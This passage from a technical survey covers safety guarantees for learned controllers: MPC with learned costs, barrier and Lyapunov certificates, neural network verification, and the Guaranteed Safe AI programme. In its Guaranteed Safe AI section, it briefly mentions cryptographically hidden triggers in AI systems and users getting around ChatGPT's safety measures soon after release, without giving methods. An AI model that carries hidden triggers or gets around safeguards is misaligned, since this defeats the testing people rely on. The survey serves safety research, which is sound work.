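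Canary trains a policy with updates like those of CPO, and Tangri and Calliess prove a worst-case bound similar to CPO's. The bound contains the same factor 1/(1−γ)² and ignores estimation errors, and no update is guaranteed to meet the probability limit. Their experiments used undiscounted costs (γ = 1), for which the bound is infinite, so the evidence for Canary is experimental. With a limit of 2%, between 87% and 100% of training runs in three simulated tasks had an average violation rate at or below the limit over the second half of training.

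In two of the tasks, every run failed the stricter Cantelli condition, which requires the mean cost to be at least seven standard deviations below L. The mean was typically 6.1 standard deviations below L in one task and 5.0 in the other. If costs were normally distributed, the violation rates at those distances would be around 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷, but the measured rates were 0.2% and 1.1%.

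## What can still be proved when the cost is learned

The safety proof for MPC relies on a model with bounded errors, constraints on the true state, and an invariant set, but not on the cost. An agent can therefore learn its cost and keep the proof if engineers still supply all three. Many agents with learned costs lack at least one of them. Some depend on the learned cost itself to stabilise the system or keep it within its limits. Others learn the constraint, the failure set or how to read the state, so even a correct proof may apply to the wrong quantity.

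### Learned costs inside hard constraints

A barrier filter makes the smallest correction that is safe now, which can force larger corrections later. Autenrieb, Spiller and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go*, trained a neural network W to predict how much correction is still to come from each state. At every step their filter solves

```
minimise over u and δ ≥ 0:    ½‖u − u_proposed‖² + ½λδ²
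subject to
    h(next state) ≥ (1 − γ)·h(state)                           (hard)
    W(next state) − W(state) + ‖u − u_proposed‖² ≤ η + δ       (soft)
```

The hard constraint is the discrete-time barrier condition, with γ between 0 and 1. Under the soft constraint, an action should reduce predicted correction by at least as much as the correction it needs now, up to a tolerance η. Its slack δ has no upper limit, so any action that meets the barrier condition also meets the soft constraint with a large enough δ, and W can never rule out the last safe action. Every action the filter chooses meets the barrier condition, so h stays nonnegative even if W is completely wrong.

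This theorem assumes an exact model and at least one permitted action from every state with h ≥ 0, where h is the clearance minus 0.6 s times the approach speed. A calculation with the paper's parameters shows that the second assumption fails in parts of its test, a simulated quadrotor flying past two spherical obstacles. If the quadrotor is 1.8 m from an obstacle and flying straight at it at 3 m/s, h is 0. After one 0.15 s step, the clearance is 1.35 m. Even with full deceleration and drag, the speed is still 2.36 m/s, so h is about −0.06, and no permitted command could have kept it at zero. None of the 100 test flights collided, but the proof still has a weak point, which is the hand-written barrier rather than the learned cost. The barrier has the same flaw as the headway rule for cars.

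The learned cost did improve performance. It cut the average total correction from 200.5 to 101.3. An MPC controller with a 15-step horizon reached 83.8, but took 25 ms per step instead of 3.3 ms. Autenrieb and colleagues also prove a bound that anyone can calculate after a run. Adding up the soft constraint over N steps cancels all the values of W except the first and last:

```
total correction ≤ W(first state) − W(last state) + N·η + sum of δ
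```

In one flight the bound was 100.7, the actual total was 93.6, and the ordinary filter needed 218.0. The bound therefore proved an improvement in that flight without assuming anything about W's accuracy.

*Cost-Matching Model Predictive Control for Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Humanoid Locomotion* (Cai, Vamvoudakis and colleagues, 2026) proves much less about safety. Its method uses the MPC model to predict the cost of recorded actions by a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid, and compares the prediction with the cost measured over the rest of the recording. Gradient descent adjusts the cost weights to reduce the squared difference. Constraint violations only add penalties during training, but in use the controller treats joint limits, the distance between the feet and the center of pressure under each foot as hard constraints.

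Their only theorem shows that, under certain smoothness conditions, training converges to a point where the gradient of the matching error is zero. They write that the hard constraints ensure "feasibility and safety in closed-loop operation", but they do not construct the invariant terminal set that the shift-and-append argument needs. Training also adjusts six gains in the model that predicts the robot's momentum. A good match between costs doesn't validate these gains, because errors can cancel. For example, a cost weight that is 20% too low offsets a model that overestimates deviations by 12%, since 0.8 · 1.12² is about 1.

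In six simulated trials with pushes, the trained controller recovered in 0.037 s on average, compared with 0.053 s for the hand-tuned one, and its peak error after a push was 4.8% lower. The published results cover tracking, effort and recovery, but not the number of constraint violations.

Dzhumageldyev and colleagues learn part of the constraint as well as the terminal cost. In one version, a network outputs the decay rate γ of the barrier condition, which is always between 0 and 1. If h is 10, a rate of 0.2 requires the next h to be at least 8, and a rate of 0.9 requires it to be at least 1, so no output of the network permits a negative h. For the car's barrier h = d − v²/(2b), full braking satisfies the condition at every such rate, so a badly trained network could not invalidate the proof.

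But their barrier depends only on the distance to an obstacle, not on speed, so a fast-moving agent may have no permitted action. They therefore had to soften the condition, and the proof no longer applies. In a task with two moving obstacles, the untrained controller hit one of them even though the penalty was 20⁷, or 1.28 billion, per unit of slack. A penalty of that size should prevent almost any avoidable violation, so the controller probably had no admissible plan left. After training, it passed the obstacles safely, as shown by a simulated run rather than a proof.

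### How much a learned cost can mislead the planner

Even if the constraints guarantee safety, a wrong cost can lead to a bad plan. Let J(p) be the true cost of a plan p and Ĵ(p) its learned cost, and suppose the two differ by at most ε for every plan the agent considers. The agent picks p̂, the plan with the lowest learned cost, while p* has the lowest true cost. Then

```
J(p̂) ≤ Ĵ(p̂) + ε       (the learned cost of p̂ is off by at most ε)
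      ≤ Ĵ(p*) + ε       (no plan has a lower learned cost than p̂)
      ≤ J(p*) + 2ε      (the learned cost of p* is off by at most ε)
```

If every plan's learned cost is within ε of its true cost, the plan with the lowest learned cost has a true cost within 2ε of the best. No smaller bound holds in general. If ε = 3, a plan with a true cost of 10 and another with a true cost of 16 can both have a learned cost of 13, and the agent may pick the worse one. If the optimiser only gets within τ of the lowest learned cost, the bound becomes 2ε + τ.

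With a small enough ε, this is also a safety guarantee. Suppose the true cost charges 500 for a collision and the best plan costs 50. The chosen plan costs at most 50 + 2ε, so it contains no collision if ε is below 225. The bound depends on the largest error, however, and a small average error is no substitute. If the learned cost is exact for every plan except one with a collision, which it underestimates by 460, that plan appears to cost 40 and the agent chooses it. (Optimisers tend to find such plans, as a later section discusses.)

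Errors can also accumulate over repeated decisions. For a planner that looks one step ahead and uses a learned value for everything beyond, Autenrieb and colleagues show that the loss is at most 2ε per step, or 2Nε over N steps. The largest error they measured for W was 20.55. If that were the true maximum, the bound over a 90-step flight would be about 3,700, or 37 times the filter's average total correction. The ε term in their filter's bound is smaller, because only the errors at the first and last states count, but the bound also includes the accumulated slack, which is not bounded in advance.

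### When the learned cost has to stabilise the system

A quadratic stage cost has its only minimum at the target. Adding a neural network to it can create other minima or make the agent prefer actions that never bring it to rest. In *Stability-informed Bayesian Optimization for MPC Cost Function Learning*, Hirt, Pfefferkorn and colleagues (2024) added a small network to the stage cost of a controller for balancing a simulated double pendulum upright. They tuned the network by Bayesian optimisation, which runs the controller with one set of weights, scores the run, and uses a statistical model of all the scores to choose the next set. Without a stability condition, many of the 400 trial controllers diverged or settled in the wrong position.

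They then tuned the controller to make the MPC's optimal cost act as a Lyapunov function. They checked this condition only at states the pendulum visited, and penalised violations without forbidding them. The final controller met the condition along its test trajectory, but many of the controllers tried during tuning did not. This result covers one trajectory and is weak evidence about other starting positions.

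A second paper, Hirt, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2024), in *Safe and Stable Closed-Loop Learning for Neural-Network-Supported Model Predictive Control*, gives a probabilistic guarantee for the trials themselves. It replaces the Lyapunov condition with a limit on the distance from the target at each step k:

```
‖x(k) − target‖ ≤ max( ρ·χᵏ·‖x(0) − target‖, ν )       with 0 < χ < 1
```

The permitted distance shrinks at each step until it reaches the tolerance ν. The margin for a set of network weights is the smallest value, over a run, of the permitted distance minus the actual distance. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an uncertainty with each prediction, predicts this margin for untried weights. The optimiser selects only weights for which the predicted margin minus β standard deviations is positive. By the theorem, the selected weights then meet the limit with probability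 at least 1−δ.

The safety guarantee rests on two assumptions. The tuning must begin with weights already known to be safe, and Hirt and colleagues supplied 100 such sets. The true margin must also lie within β standard deviations of the prediction, for all weights in the search region, with probability at least 1−δ. Published theorems give values of β that ensure this under conditions on the unknown function, but these values are often very conservative. Hirt and colleagues instead used β = 0.5 and β = 2, with the δ that a normal distribution would imply, 61.7% and 4.6%. In 400 trials at each setting, 26 runs broke the limit with β = 0.5 and 3 with β = 2, well below the roughly 247 and 18 that those values of δ would allow.

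The double pendulum test was not trivial, since it involved 43 tunable weights and the controller's model had the wrong masses and lengths. But each trial started from one position and ran for a limited time, while the paper's definition of stability covers every starting state in a region and all later times. The guarantee also covers only stability. MPC enforces limits on the control input whatever the cost function, but it can't enforce limits on the state when its model is wrong. Engineers would have to add the state limits to the tuning as further probabilistic conditions.

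### When the learned cost has to keep the system within limits

Chatzikiriakos, Wabersich and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Soft Constrained MPC Value Functions*, state exactly how accurate a learned cost must be to replace the constraints. To save computation, their controller solves only a one-step problem:

```
minimise over u within the actuator limits:    ℓ(x, u) + V̂(f(x, u))
```

V̂ is a neural approximation of V, the optimal cost of a full MPC problem. The one-step problem does not enforce the state limits, so V̂ has to be high for states beyond them. The training data therefore come from a soft-constrained MPC problem with tightened limits. If the real limit is 1, the tightened limit is 1−η, and each unit beyond it adds ρ to the cost. V is then above ηρ for any state beyond the real limit.

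Let V_max be an upper bound on V over the states from which the tightened problem has a solution without slack, and let ε̂ be the largest difference between V̂ and V. The main condition is

```
ηρ ≥ V_max + 4ε̂
```

The proof follows the value from one step to the next.

1. The system starts where V is at most V_max, so V̂ is at most V_max + ε̂.
2. V would not increase under the exact controller, and the approximation errors can raise V̂ by at most 2ε̂ in one step. The next V̂ is therefore at most V_max + 3ε̂.
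3. The true value V there is at most V_max + 4ε̂, which is no more than ηρ, so the state is within the real limits.
4. If the system has left the set where V_max applies, the stage cost must exceed 2ε̂. V̂ then falls at the next step, and the errors can't accumulate.

The theorem also assumes that the model is exact and that the system stays in the region where V exists. As with exact penalties, the weight ρ must exceed a threshold, which here rises with the learning error.

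Chatzikiriakos and colleagues used a simulated mass on a nonlinear spring as their test system, with position and speed both limited to between −1 and 1. With η = 0.3 and ρ = 1,000, ηρ is 300. V_max is at most 154, so the main condition allows errors up to 36.5. The condition on the stage cost is stricter and allows errors only up to about 0.25. They trained two networks on 729 states, one for the ordinary cost and one for the steep penalty. On 1,000 random states the error was about 0.0011, less than 1/200 of the stricter limit.

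This is a strong result for a system with two state variables, but the theorem needs the error bound to hold at every state in the region. If all 1,000 sampled errors were below 0.25, one could conclude with 95% confidence that at most 0.3% of states, by area, have larger errors, but the controller might still steer the system into those states.

### Why the largest error is normally unknown

A learned function can fit its training data well and still be wrong by any amount outside that data. Suppose a car's true stopping distance from speed v is v²/10, and the car learns this distance from runs at 5 to 10 m/s by fitting the line 1.5v − 5. In this range the line is off by at most 0.63 m. At 20 m/s it predicts 25 m instead of 40 m, so a car that starts braking 25 m from a wall hits it at about 12 m/s.

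Even between training examples, bounding the error requires a limit on how fast it can change. The 729 training states for the spring form an even grid, and no state is more than 0.054 from a grid point. If the error were zero at every grid point and changed by less than 4.6 per unit of distance, it would stay below 0.25 everywhere. But the penalty makes the true value change by at least 1,000 per unit once the state passes the tightened limit. To bound the error there, an engineer has to show that the network's slope stays close to the true function's, and samples of the error don't show this. Formal verification, covered in the next section, can sometimes prove it for small networks.

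Grids don't work for latent states. Even with only two grid points per number, a latent state of 192 numbers would need 2¹⁹² points, or about 6 × 10⁵⁷. Real scenes produce only a small fraction of the possible latent states, but nobody has a formula for which ones, and a world model may predict others.

The average error can also be much smaller than the worst. W had a mean error of 1.62 over the 100 test starts of the quadrotor. The error was at most about 5.8 for 95% of starts, but the largest was 20.55. Autenrieb and colleagues state that these figures are not bounds. They measured the errors against the best solutions a numerical optimiser found, since the exact optimal cost is unknown even at the test points.

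A learned cost can come with an estimate of its own uncertainty, which the planner adds to the cost. *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning-Augmented Model Predictive Control* (Li and Lee, 2026) does this for the terminal cost in controlling a simulated chemical reactor. The planner minimises the predicted cost plus three standard deviations, which discourages it from ending plans where it has little data. Across five random seeds, squared tracking error averaged 80.5% lower than with the same model predictive controller without a terminal cost.

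The standard deviation is not a bound ε, though. It depends on the assumed form of the cost function, and Li and Lee point out that it doesn't measure the difference between the simulator and the real plant. More simulated runs would shrink the standard deviation but not that difference. Li and Lee also caution that constraints and penalties on undisturbed predictions don't guarantee that a disturbed plant stays within its limits.

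### Learned readings, failure sets and safety values

A fixed cost formula has no training error of its own, but errors in its input still affect its output. If the cost changes by at most L per metre and the encoder's distance estimate is off by e metres, the cost can be wrong by up to L·e. Input errors affect a fixed constraint in the same way.

Suppose an encoder overestimates the car's distance to the wall by 10%. The car travels at 20 m/s and needs 40 m to stop, so it starts braking when the reading is 40 m. The true distance is then 40/1.1 = 36.4 m, and the car hits the wall at about 6 m/s (√(400 − 2·5·36.4) ≈ 6). The planner detects the problem too late to stop. After 0.1 s of full braking, the car needs 38.03 m but the reading is 37.83 m, so the shifted plan, which should have been admissible, ends beyond the wall. The model, brakes and formula are correct, and only the input is wrong.

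If engineers know that the reading is never more than 10% too high, they can divide it by 1.1. The car then starts braking at a reading of 44 m, and stops 4 m early if the reading was exact. The 10% limit must hold in every scene the car might meet, including fog, glare and unfamiliar walls. If no particular number in the latent state represents distance, engineers first need a way to extract the distance, and a limit on the error of the extraction.

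Learned constraints allow a similar correction. If ĝ approximates g with an error of at most ε, the planner can guarantee that every accepted state satisfies the true constraint g(x) ≤ 0 by requiring ĝ(x) ≤ −ε. But the smaller set of states that meet this tighter constraint may no longer be invariant.

Wang and colleagues prove recursive feasibility if the safety value function V in their terminal constraint is exact. Their robot arm has too many state variables to compute V on a grid, so they used a neural approximation V̂, trained to nearly satisfy the reachability equation and to match approximate solutions at selected points. They write that "formal guarantees on the learned safety value function are not available".

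A known error bound would restore only part of the proof. Suppose the learned V̂ were within ε of the true V everywhere, and each plan had to end with V̂ ≥ ε. Then V would be nonnegative at the end of the plan, so a safe continuation would exist. But along that continuation V might be exactly zero and V̂ as low as −ε. The shifted plan would then fail the learned constraint, and the planner might find no admissible plan at the next step. The agent could still follow its old plan to the end, but it would then need a backup controller that finds the safe continuation.

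Wang and colleagues used a margin of 0.05 and found that larger margins could make the optimisation harder and the solver unstable. Their method kept the simulated arm clear of the obstacle in 417 of 500 trials. The success rate was 80% with the shortest horizon and 88% with the longest, compared with 53% and 84% for MPC without the learned constraint. A filter based on the same V̂ did slightly better than their method at three of the five horizons. On a real arm with a virtual obstacle, their method was safe in 8 of 10 trials, plain MPC in 3 and the filter in 4, though with so few trials the differences could be due to chance. The learned function helped with short horizons, but it did not prevent all failures. With an exact V and a solver that always succeeds, no trial that starts in the safe set would fail.

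### Missing guarantees and the assumptions that would restore them

Each assumption in the table has to hold for every state or plan the agent may encounter, so a finite number of successful trials can't establish it. All rows except those on model parameters and state readings also assume that the model and the state reading are accurate, or that the engineer has tightened the constraints to cover their known errors.

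| What the agent learns | Guarantee that is absent | Assumption that would restore it |
|---|---|---|
| Performance cost only | A limit on how much worse the chosen plan is than the best one | The learned cost is within a known ε of the true cost on every plan considered |
| Terminal cost | Convergence to the target | In the terminal set, each step of the terminal controller lowers the terminal cost by at least the stage cost |
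| Model parameters | The real system respects the constraints | The model error has a known bound, and the planner has tightened constraints and an invariant terminal set |
| Decay rate of a barrier, with slack | The system stays in the safe set | A permitted action exists from every safe state at every rate the network can output, so the slack is unnecessary |
| Stage cost tuned by trials | Stability from starting states outside the trials | The MPC's optimal cost falls at every step from every state in the region |
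| Value function that replaces the constraints | The state stays within its limits | The error is at most ε̂ throughout the region, ηρ ≥ V_max + 4ε̂, and the stage cost exceeds 2ε̂ where required |
| State reading | The constraints hold for the true state | The reading error has a known bound, and the planner tightens the constraints to match |
| Failure set | The agent avoids real failures | The learned set contains every state that is truly unsafe |
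| Safety value function | Recursive feasibility | The learned safe set is invariant and contains no unsafe state, and the solver or a backup controller always finds a safe action |

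## Formal verification of neural cost, barrier and value functions

Software can sometimes prove that a trained network satisfies an inequality at every state in a region, because the network is a formula whose constants are all known. A verifier takes a range for each input, such as distances from 0 to 100 m and speeds from 0 to 20 m/s, and calculates limits that the network's output can't exceed for any inputs in those ranges.

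### Bounding a small network

Many networks alternate weighted sums with the function ReLU(y) = max(0, y), which replaces negative numbers with zero. A very small example is

```
f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x−1)        for x between 0 and 2
```

The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1, so its true range is [0, 1].

Interval bound propagation calculates a range for each operation separately. ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 2, and ReLU(x−1) between 0 and 1, so their difference lies between 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2. These bounds are correct but loose, because the method treats the x in each term as if it could vary independently. An output of −1 would need x = 0 in the first term and x = 2 in the second.

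Linear bound propagation keeps x in the calculation by placing each ReLU between two straight lines. If the input y lies between a negative number ℓ and a positive number u, then

```
αy ≤ ReLU(y) ≤ u(y − ℓ)/(u − ℓ)        for any α between 0 and 1
```

In the example, ReLU(x) equals x because x is never negative. The input of ReLU(x−1) runs from −1 to 1, so its upper line is x/2 and its lower line is α(x−1). The output f therefore lies between x/2 and x − α(x−1). Setting α = 0 gives the range [0, 2], while α = 1 gives the exact range, [0, 1]. In larger networks, even the best choice of slopes usually gives bounds wider than the true range.

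Branch and bound removes the slack by splitting the box and bounding each part. After a split at x = 1, the bounds are exact for any α. On [0, 1] the second ReLU outputs 0, so f = x, and on [1, 2] it outputs x − 1, so f = x − (x − 1) = 1. Interval bounds can't cancel the two x's, so they still give [0, 2] on [1, 2] and would need pieces 0.01 wide to come within 0.01 of the true value.

*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier that combines these steps. It first searches for a violation by gradient descent, then tries one pass of linear bounds, and only then starts splitting, processing tens of thousands of boxes at a time on a graphics processor. It returns "verified", "falsified" or, if time runs out, "unknown". An unknown result may only mean that the bounds are too loose, so it is not evidence of a violation.

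Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) finds exact ranges for ReLU networks. It represents each undecided ReLU, z = ReLU(y), with a switch a that is either 0 or 1:

```
z ≥ 0,    z ≥ y,    z ≤ u·a,    z ≤ y − ℓ(1 − a)
```

These constraints force z = y when a = 1 and z = 0 when a = 0. The example has one undecided ReLU, so the solver has at most two linear problems to solve. With 100 undecided ReLUs there are up to 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, although solvers can rule out many at once. Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers instead search for an input that violates the property, and the property holds if they prove that none exists. Some SMT solvers also accept sines and other smooth functions that appear in robot dynamics. According to Li and colleagues, both approaches typically scale poorly, partly because they make little use of graphics processors.

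### Conditions for a barrier or Lyapunov function

To certify a trained barrier function h, a verifier has to prove three statements:

```
1.  h(x) ≥ 0 for every initial state x
2.  h(x) < 0 for every x in the failure set
3.  for every x with h(x) ≥ 0, some permitted u gives dh/dt ≥ −γh(x)
```

The system then starts in the set h ≥ 0, suitable control can keep it there, and the set contains no failure state.

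Statement 3 is the hardest to check because dh/dt is the product of the network's slopes and the dynamics. In *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025) calculate linear bounds for the slopes as well as for h. They replace the dynamics in each small region with a linear approximation plus a proven error range. If the action enters the dynamics linearly, only the ends of each actuator's range need checking, which for the car means full braking and full acceleration.

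For a Lyapunov function V, the verifier must prove that V falls by at least a fixed share κ at every step. Li and colleagues warn that this check is likely to fail over a whole box even when V is a valid certificate for a smaller set inside it. They therefore verify a weaker condition, which is that for every state x in the box with V(x) below some level ρ, the next state is still in the box and its V is at most (1−κ)V(x). The states in the box with V below ρ then form an invariant set from which the system converges to its target.

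MPC loses its convergence proof when its terminal cost is a trained critic. The same method could restore the proof by checking the decrease condition throughout the terminal set. However, both sides of that condition shrink to zero at the target, so any slack in the bounds there prevents a proof. For a similar reason, Li and colleagues exclude a small neighbourhood of the target when verifying continuous-time systems, and prove only that the system reaches that neighbourhood.

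### Retraining on counterexamples

If a candidate fails, the state where it fails can become a training example. Suppose the car starts 70 m from the wall at any speed up to 20 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s². Three rounds of training and checking might go as follows.

1. The learner proposes h = d − 1.8v, the headway rule. The verifier returns the state where this rule failed before, d = 36 m and v = 20 m/s.
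2. Training on this state makes the function steeper, h = d − 4v. Full braking now changes h by 20 − v, which is never negative in this speed range. But the verifier finds an initial state with negative h, since 70 − 4·20 = −10.
3. The learner adds a ReLU, h = d − 2v − 2·ReLU(v−10). The lowest h in any initial state is 70 − 40 − 20 = 10. Full braking changes h by 10 − v below 10 m/s and by 20 − v above it, so h can always stay nonnegative, and the verifier accepts the function.

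The accepted function has two straight pieces of equal width and requires 60 m of clearance at 20 m/s, although the car can stop in 40 m. The best function of this type with n equal pieces requires 40(1 + 1/n) m, or 44 m for ten pieces. A larger network can therefore certify a larger safe set, but it takes longer to verify.

*Automated and Formal Synthesis of Neural Barrier Certificates for Dynamical Models* (2020) uses this loop with an SMT solver as the verifier, and stops when no counterexample exists or time runs out. The learner can use any training method, because a bad candidate can't pass a correct verifier. But the loop may never finish, since correcting one violation can cause another elsewhere. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) argues for searching the state space for counterexamples more globally than gradient descent does, to capture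 the shape of the failing region. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) trains a controller and a Lyapunov function together on a growing region, then removes the remaining counterexamples.

Another approach builds verification into training. In *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026) pass whole sets of states through the network, bound its output over each set, and penalise the worst value within those bounds. Because the bounds cover every state in the sets, a loss of zero proves that none of those states violates the barrier conditions, whereas ordinary training can reach zero loss on its samples and still leave violations between them.

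### Guarantees from sampled dynamics

All three statements refer to the dynamics, so a proof normally needs a formula for them. Strong, Bridgeman and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees*, use recorded transitions instead, each with a state, an action and the next state. They join the sampled states into triangles and make the barrier function linear on each one, which also makes it a ReLU network. An optimiser then chooses the values at the corners so that the barrier condition holds there with a margin of

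```
b·L·c
```

Here b is an upper bound on the slope of the barrier function, and c is the largest distance between a triangle's corners. L is a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the next state can change with the current state and action. If the condition holds with this margin at the corners, it holds everywhere inside the triangle.

In Strong and colleagues' nonlinear test, L was 4.05 and the samples were 0.02 apart, so c was about 0.028 and L·c about 0.11. The margin therefore equals the largest change in the barrier function over a distance of 0.11, in a region 2 units wide. With samples 0.1 apart, the distance would be 0.57, which would leave little room for a safe set. The test used 10,201 sampled states for two state variables. A uniform grid with the same spacing would need 104 million for four variables, though Strong and colleagues can limit added samples to places where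 the triangles need refining, such as the edge of the safe set.

"Deterministic" means that the guarantee has no failure probability, but it still depends on the constant L, which Strong and colleagues assume is known. They point to methods for estimating it from data, but an estimate that is too low would invalidate the proof, because the dynamics could then change faster between samples than the margin allows.

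### Sizes and running times

Vertovec and colleagues compared their verifier with dReal, an SMT solver, on the same trained networks. Their verifier took 1.7 and 5.8 s on two barrier functions, each with two layers of 64 neurons, while dReal took 635 and 1,820 s. On the largest network, with layers of 128, 256 and 128 neurons, their verifier took 145 s and dReal timed out. All these runs used a graphics card with only 6 GB of memory. The slowest proof took 36 minutes and about three million regions for a network with two layers of 64 neurons, so the number of neurons was not the main limit. None of the systems had more than four state variables.

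Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026), in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, certified the safety of a simulated network of oscillators with 13,659 state variables in 787 s. This was possible because the system is monotone, which means that raising any state variable or input now never lowers any state variable later. The failure set must also be upper-closed, so raising a variable never turns an unsafe state into a safe one. The worst state in a box of states is therefore always its upper corner. Because the certificate is monotone too, the proof only has to check two corners of each box, and it took only 13,666 simulator queries for the oscillator network.

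The car meets both conditions if its state is written as (−d, v). A higher speed or a smaller distance now never leads to a lower speed or a greater distance later, and it never makes a collision state safe. A robot crossing a room with an obstacle in the middle doesn't meet the second condition in its position coordinates, because it is safe on both sides of the obstacle. Alavi and colleagues note that any system can be embedded in a larger monotone one, but their large-scale results are for systems that are already monotone.

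| Source | What the method assumes | State variables | Certificate | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertovec and colleagues | Known dynamics | 2 to 4 | Network with up to 128, 256 and 128 neurons | 1.7 s to 36 min |
| Strong and colleagues | Sampled transitions and a known Lipschitz constant | 2 | Piecewise linear function, mostly on 441 or 10,201 sampled states | 1 to 110 s per iteration, 23 to 10,000 iterations |
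| Alavi and colleagues | Monotone system, upper-closed failure set and a simulator | 2 to 13,659 | Monotone network | 5 s to 3.9 h |

### Safety value functions

A neural approximation V̂ of the safety value function can also have errors that a verifier might bound. *ConDR* (2026) explains that V̂ is exact only if its residual, the amount by which it fails to satisfy the reachability equation, is zero everywhere. A positive residual pushes V̂ above the true value, so some unsafe states count as safe. *ConDR* therefore trains V̂ to err on the low side, which makes such mistakes less likely but doesn't by itself rule them out.

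*Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* (2025) proves a bound on the residual over the whole region and uses it to derive outer and inner approximations of the reachable set. If that set consists of the states from which failure is unavoidable, every state outside the outer approximation is safe. *Verifiable Safety Q-Filters via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Multiplicative Q-Networks* (2025) applies mixed-integer verification to a related function that scores actions as well as states. *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis* (2025) corrects the learned safe set with conformal prediction, so its guarantee is only probabilistic.

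### Verifying the cost, the plan or the closed loop

A proof about a learned cost network covers only the network. A verifier might prove, for example, that every state in which the car hits the wall has a learned cost of at least 500. If the other cost terms are nonnegative and a safe plan has a total cost of 50, a planner that finds the lowest-cost plan will never choose one with a predicted collision. This would rule out the earlier example, in which the learned cost underestimated a single collision, but it would not help if the world model failed to predict the collision.

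Verifiers can also check a single plan. Li and colleagues treat the total cost as a function of the planned actions and use branch and bound to find the lowest-cost sequence, along with a lower bound on the cost of every other plan. If the best plan found has a cost of 52 and the bound is 50, that plan is at most 2 above the true minimum. The proof holds only for the current state, so the agent needs a new one in each planning cycle. It also doesn't check whether the learned cost function penalises unsafe outcomes, so a plan with provably minimal cost can still include a collision.

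Safety over time requires a proof about the closed loop, in which each action determines the next state and each state determines the next action. Li and colleagues' closed-loop proofs assume a controller u = π(x) that engineers can write as a fixed sequence of operations, such as a neural network. A planner that draws hundreds of random action sequences in each of 30 rounds is hard to write in this form. Engineers can instead verify a barrier function and impose its condition on the planner as a hard constraint. By Statement 3, a permitted action exists in every state of the safe set, so the proof covers any planner that meets the constraint, whatever its cost function. A planner that holds each action for 0.1 s needs the discrete-time version of the condition.

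Even a closed-loop proof applies only to the model used in the calculation. In *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*, both the closed-loop dynamics and the function that defines the safe set are networks trained on samples, so the certificate applies only to those networks. A proof can allow for a known range of disturbances, as in tube MPC, but for a real robot that range has to come from physics or measurements, because a verifier can only compare formulas.

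### Agents that plan from images

Engineers can't list the pixel values that mean "a person is in the way", so a proof about a system that uses camera images has to rely on a trained failure classifier. The dynamics model is also a large network. V-JEPA 2-AC's predictor has 300 million parameters, while the largest barrier network that Vertovec and colleagues verified has about 66,000. Splitting the range of every number in V-JEPA 2-AC's latent state is impractical, and so is covering the latent space with a grid.

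The shape of the input region is another problem. Most points in a large box of pixel values are noise that no camera would ever record, so a network may behave badly on them without posing danger. A small box around one recorded image avoids this but covers only small changes to its pixels, which excludes the same scene in fog, where most pixels change a lot. *GUARDIAN* (2026) combines network verification with reachability for systems whose perception models are under attack. Small boxes fit that problem better, since an attacker may be limited to small changes.

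Current tools could verify a barrier function that takes as input a few physical quantities, such as distance and speed, extracted from the latent state. The safety guarantee also needs a bound on the extraction error, which neither that proof nor verification over small pixel changes to an image provides.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose to build AI systems in general around proofs of this type. The 17 authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, as well as several specialists in formal verification. Their programme has three components:

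- A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings. It should cover every future effect that matters for safety and, where feasible, overestimate the range of possible outcomes.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. Ideally, society would set the acceptable risk through collective deliberation.
- A verifier produces a guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can be a proof, a limit on the probability of harm, or an estimate that converges to such a limit with more computation.

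Dalrymple and colleagues mainly argue that testing can't provide enough confidence for highly capable systems. Testers may miss a failure, and someone may have hidden a trigger that is cryptographically hard to find. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safety measures within a day of its release. Conditions may also change after testing. For instance, human drivers may become more aggressive around driverless cars once they are used to them. The paper compares this with bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of structures later cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade.

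The comparison supports the value of theory, but engineers know a bridge's loads and materials well enough to put limits on them, and many AI systems lack that advantage. A home robot would need a world model that includes children, pets and visitors. Dalrymple and colleagues answer this kind of objection with conservative models, which work like the assumption that the car's brakes deliver 4 m/s² when they usually deliver 5. This works well when physics limits the possible outcomes, but a model that allows people to do anything they physically could might permit the robot only to stand still.

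Specifications are also difficult to write, because "harm" and "cause" are hard to define formally, as Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest defining such terms for particular contexts, or using several specifications at once, which could be learned. A context-specific definition can work well, as the distance to a wall does for the car. A learned specification has the same problem as the trained failure classifier.

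Verifiers are also far from handling the largest networks, but the programme may not need them to. Its guarantee applies to a whole system, including the hardware and software around the AI, so a small verified filter could check the actions of a large unverified agent. The predictive safety filters in earlier sections already correct a neural network's actions in this way. An unreliable system could also search for the proofs, as long as a reliable program checks them. *LLM2Cert* (2026) has language models propose certificates and checks them with SMT solvers and the proof checker Lean.

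Since 2024, Vertovec, Strong, Alavi and their colleagues have made progress on the verifier. In each case, people supply the failure set, along with a formula for the dynamics, a Lipschitz constant or a simulator. The programme's prospects outside such settings depend mostly on whether anyone can build a world model that is conservative enough to be true but still lets the agent do something useful.

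## Statistical guarantees from test data and online calibration

Statistical methods treat the agent as a black box and count how often it fails. Unlike formal verification, they don't need a formula for the network, so they work for networks of any size. But their guarantees hold only with a stated probability, and most apply only to situations like those in the data.

### Counting failures in independent trials

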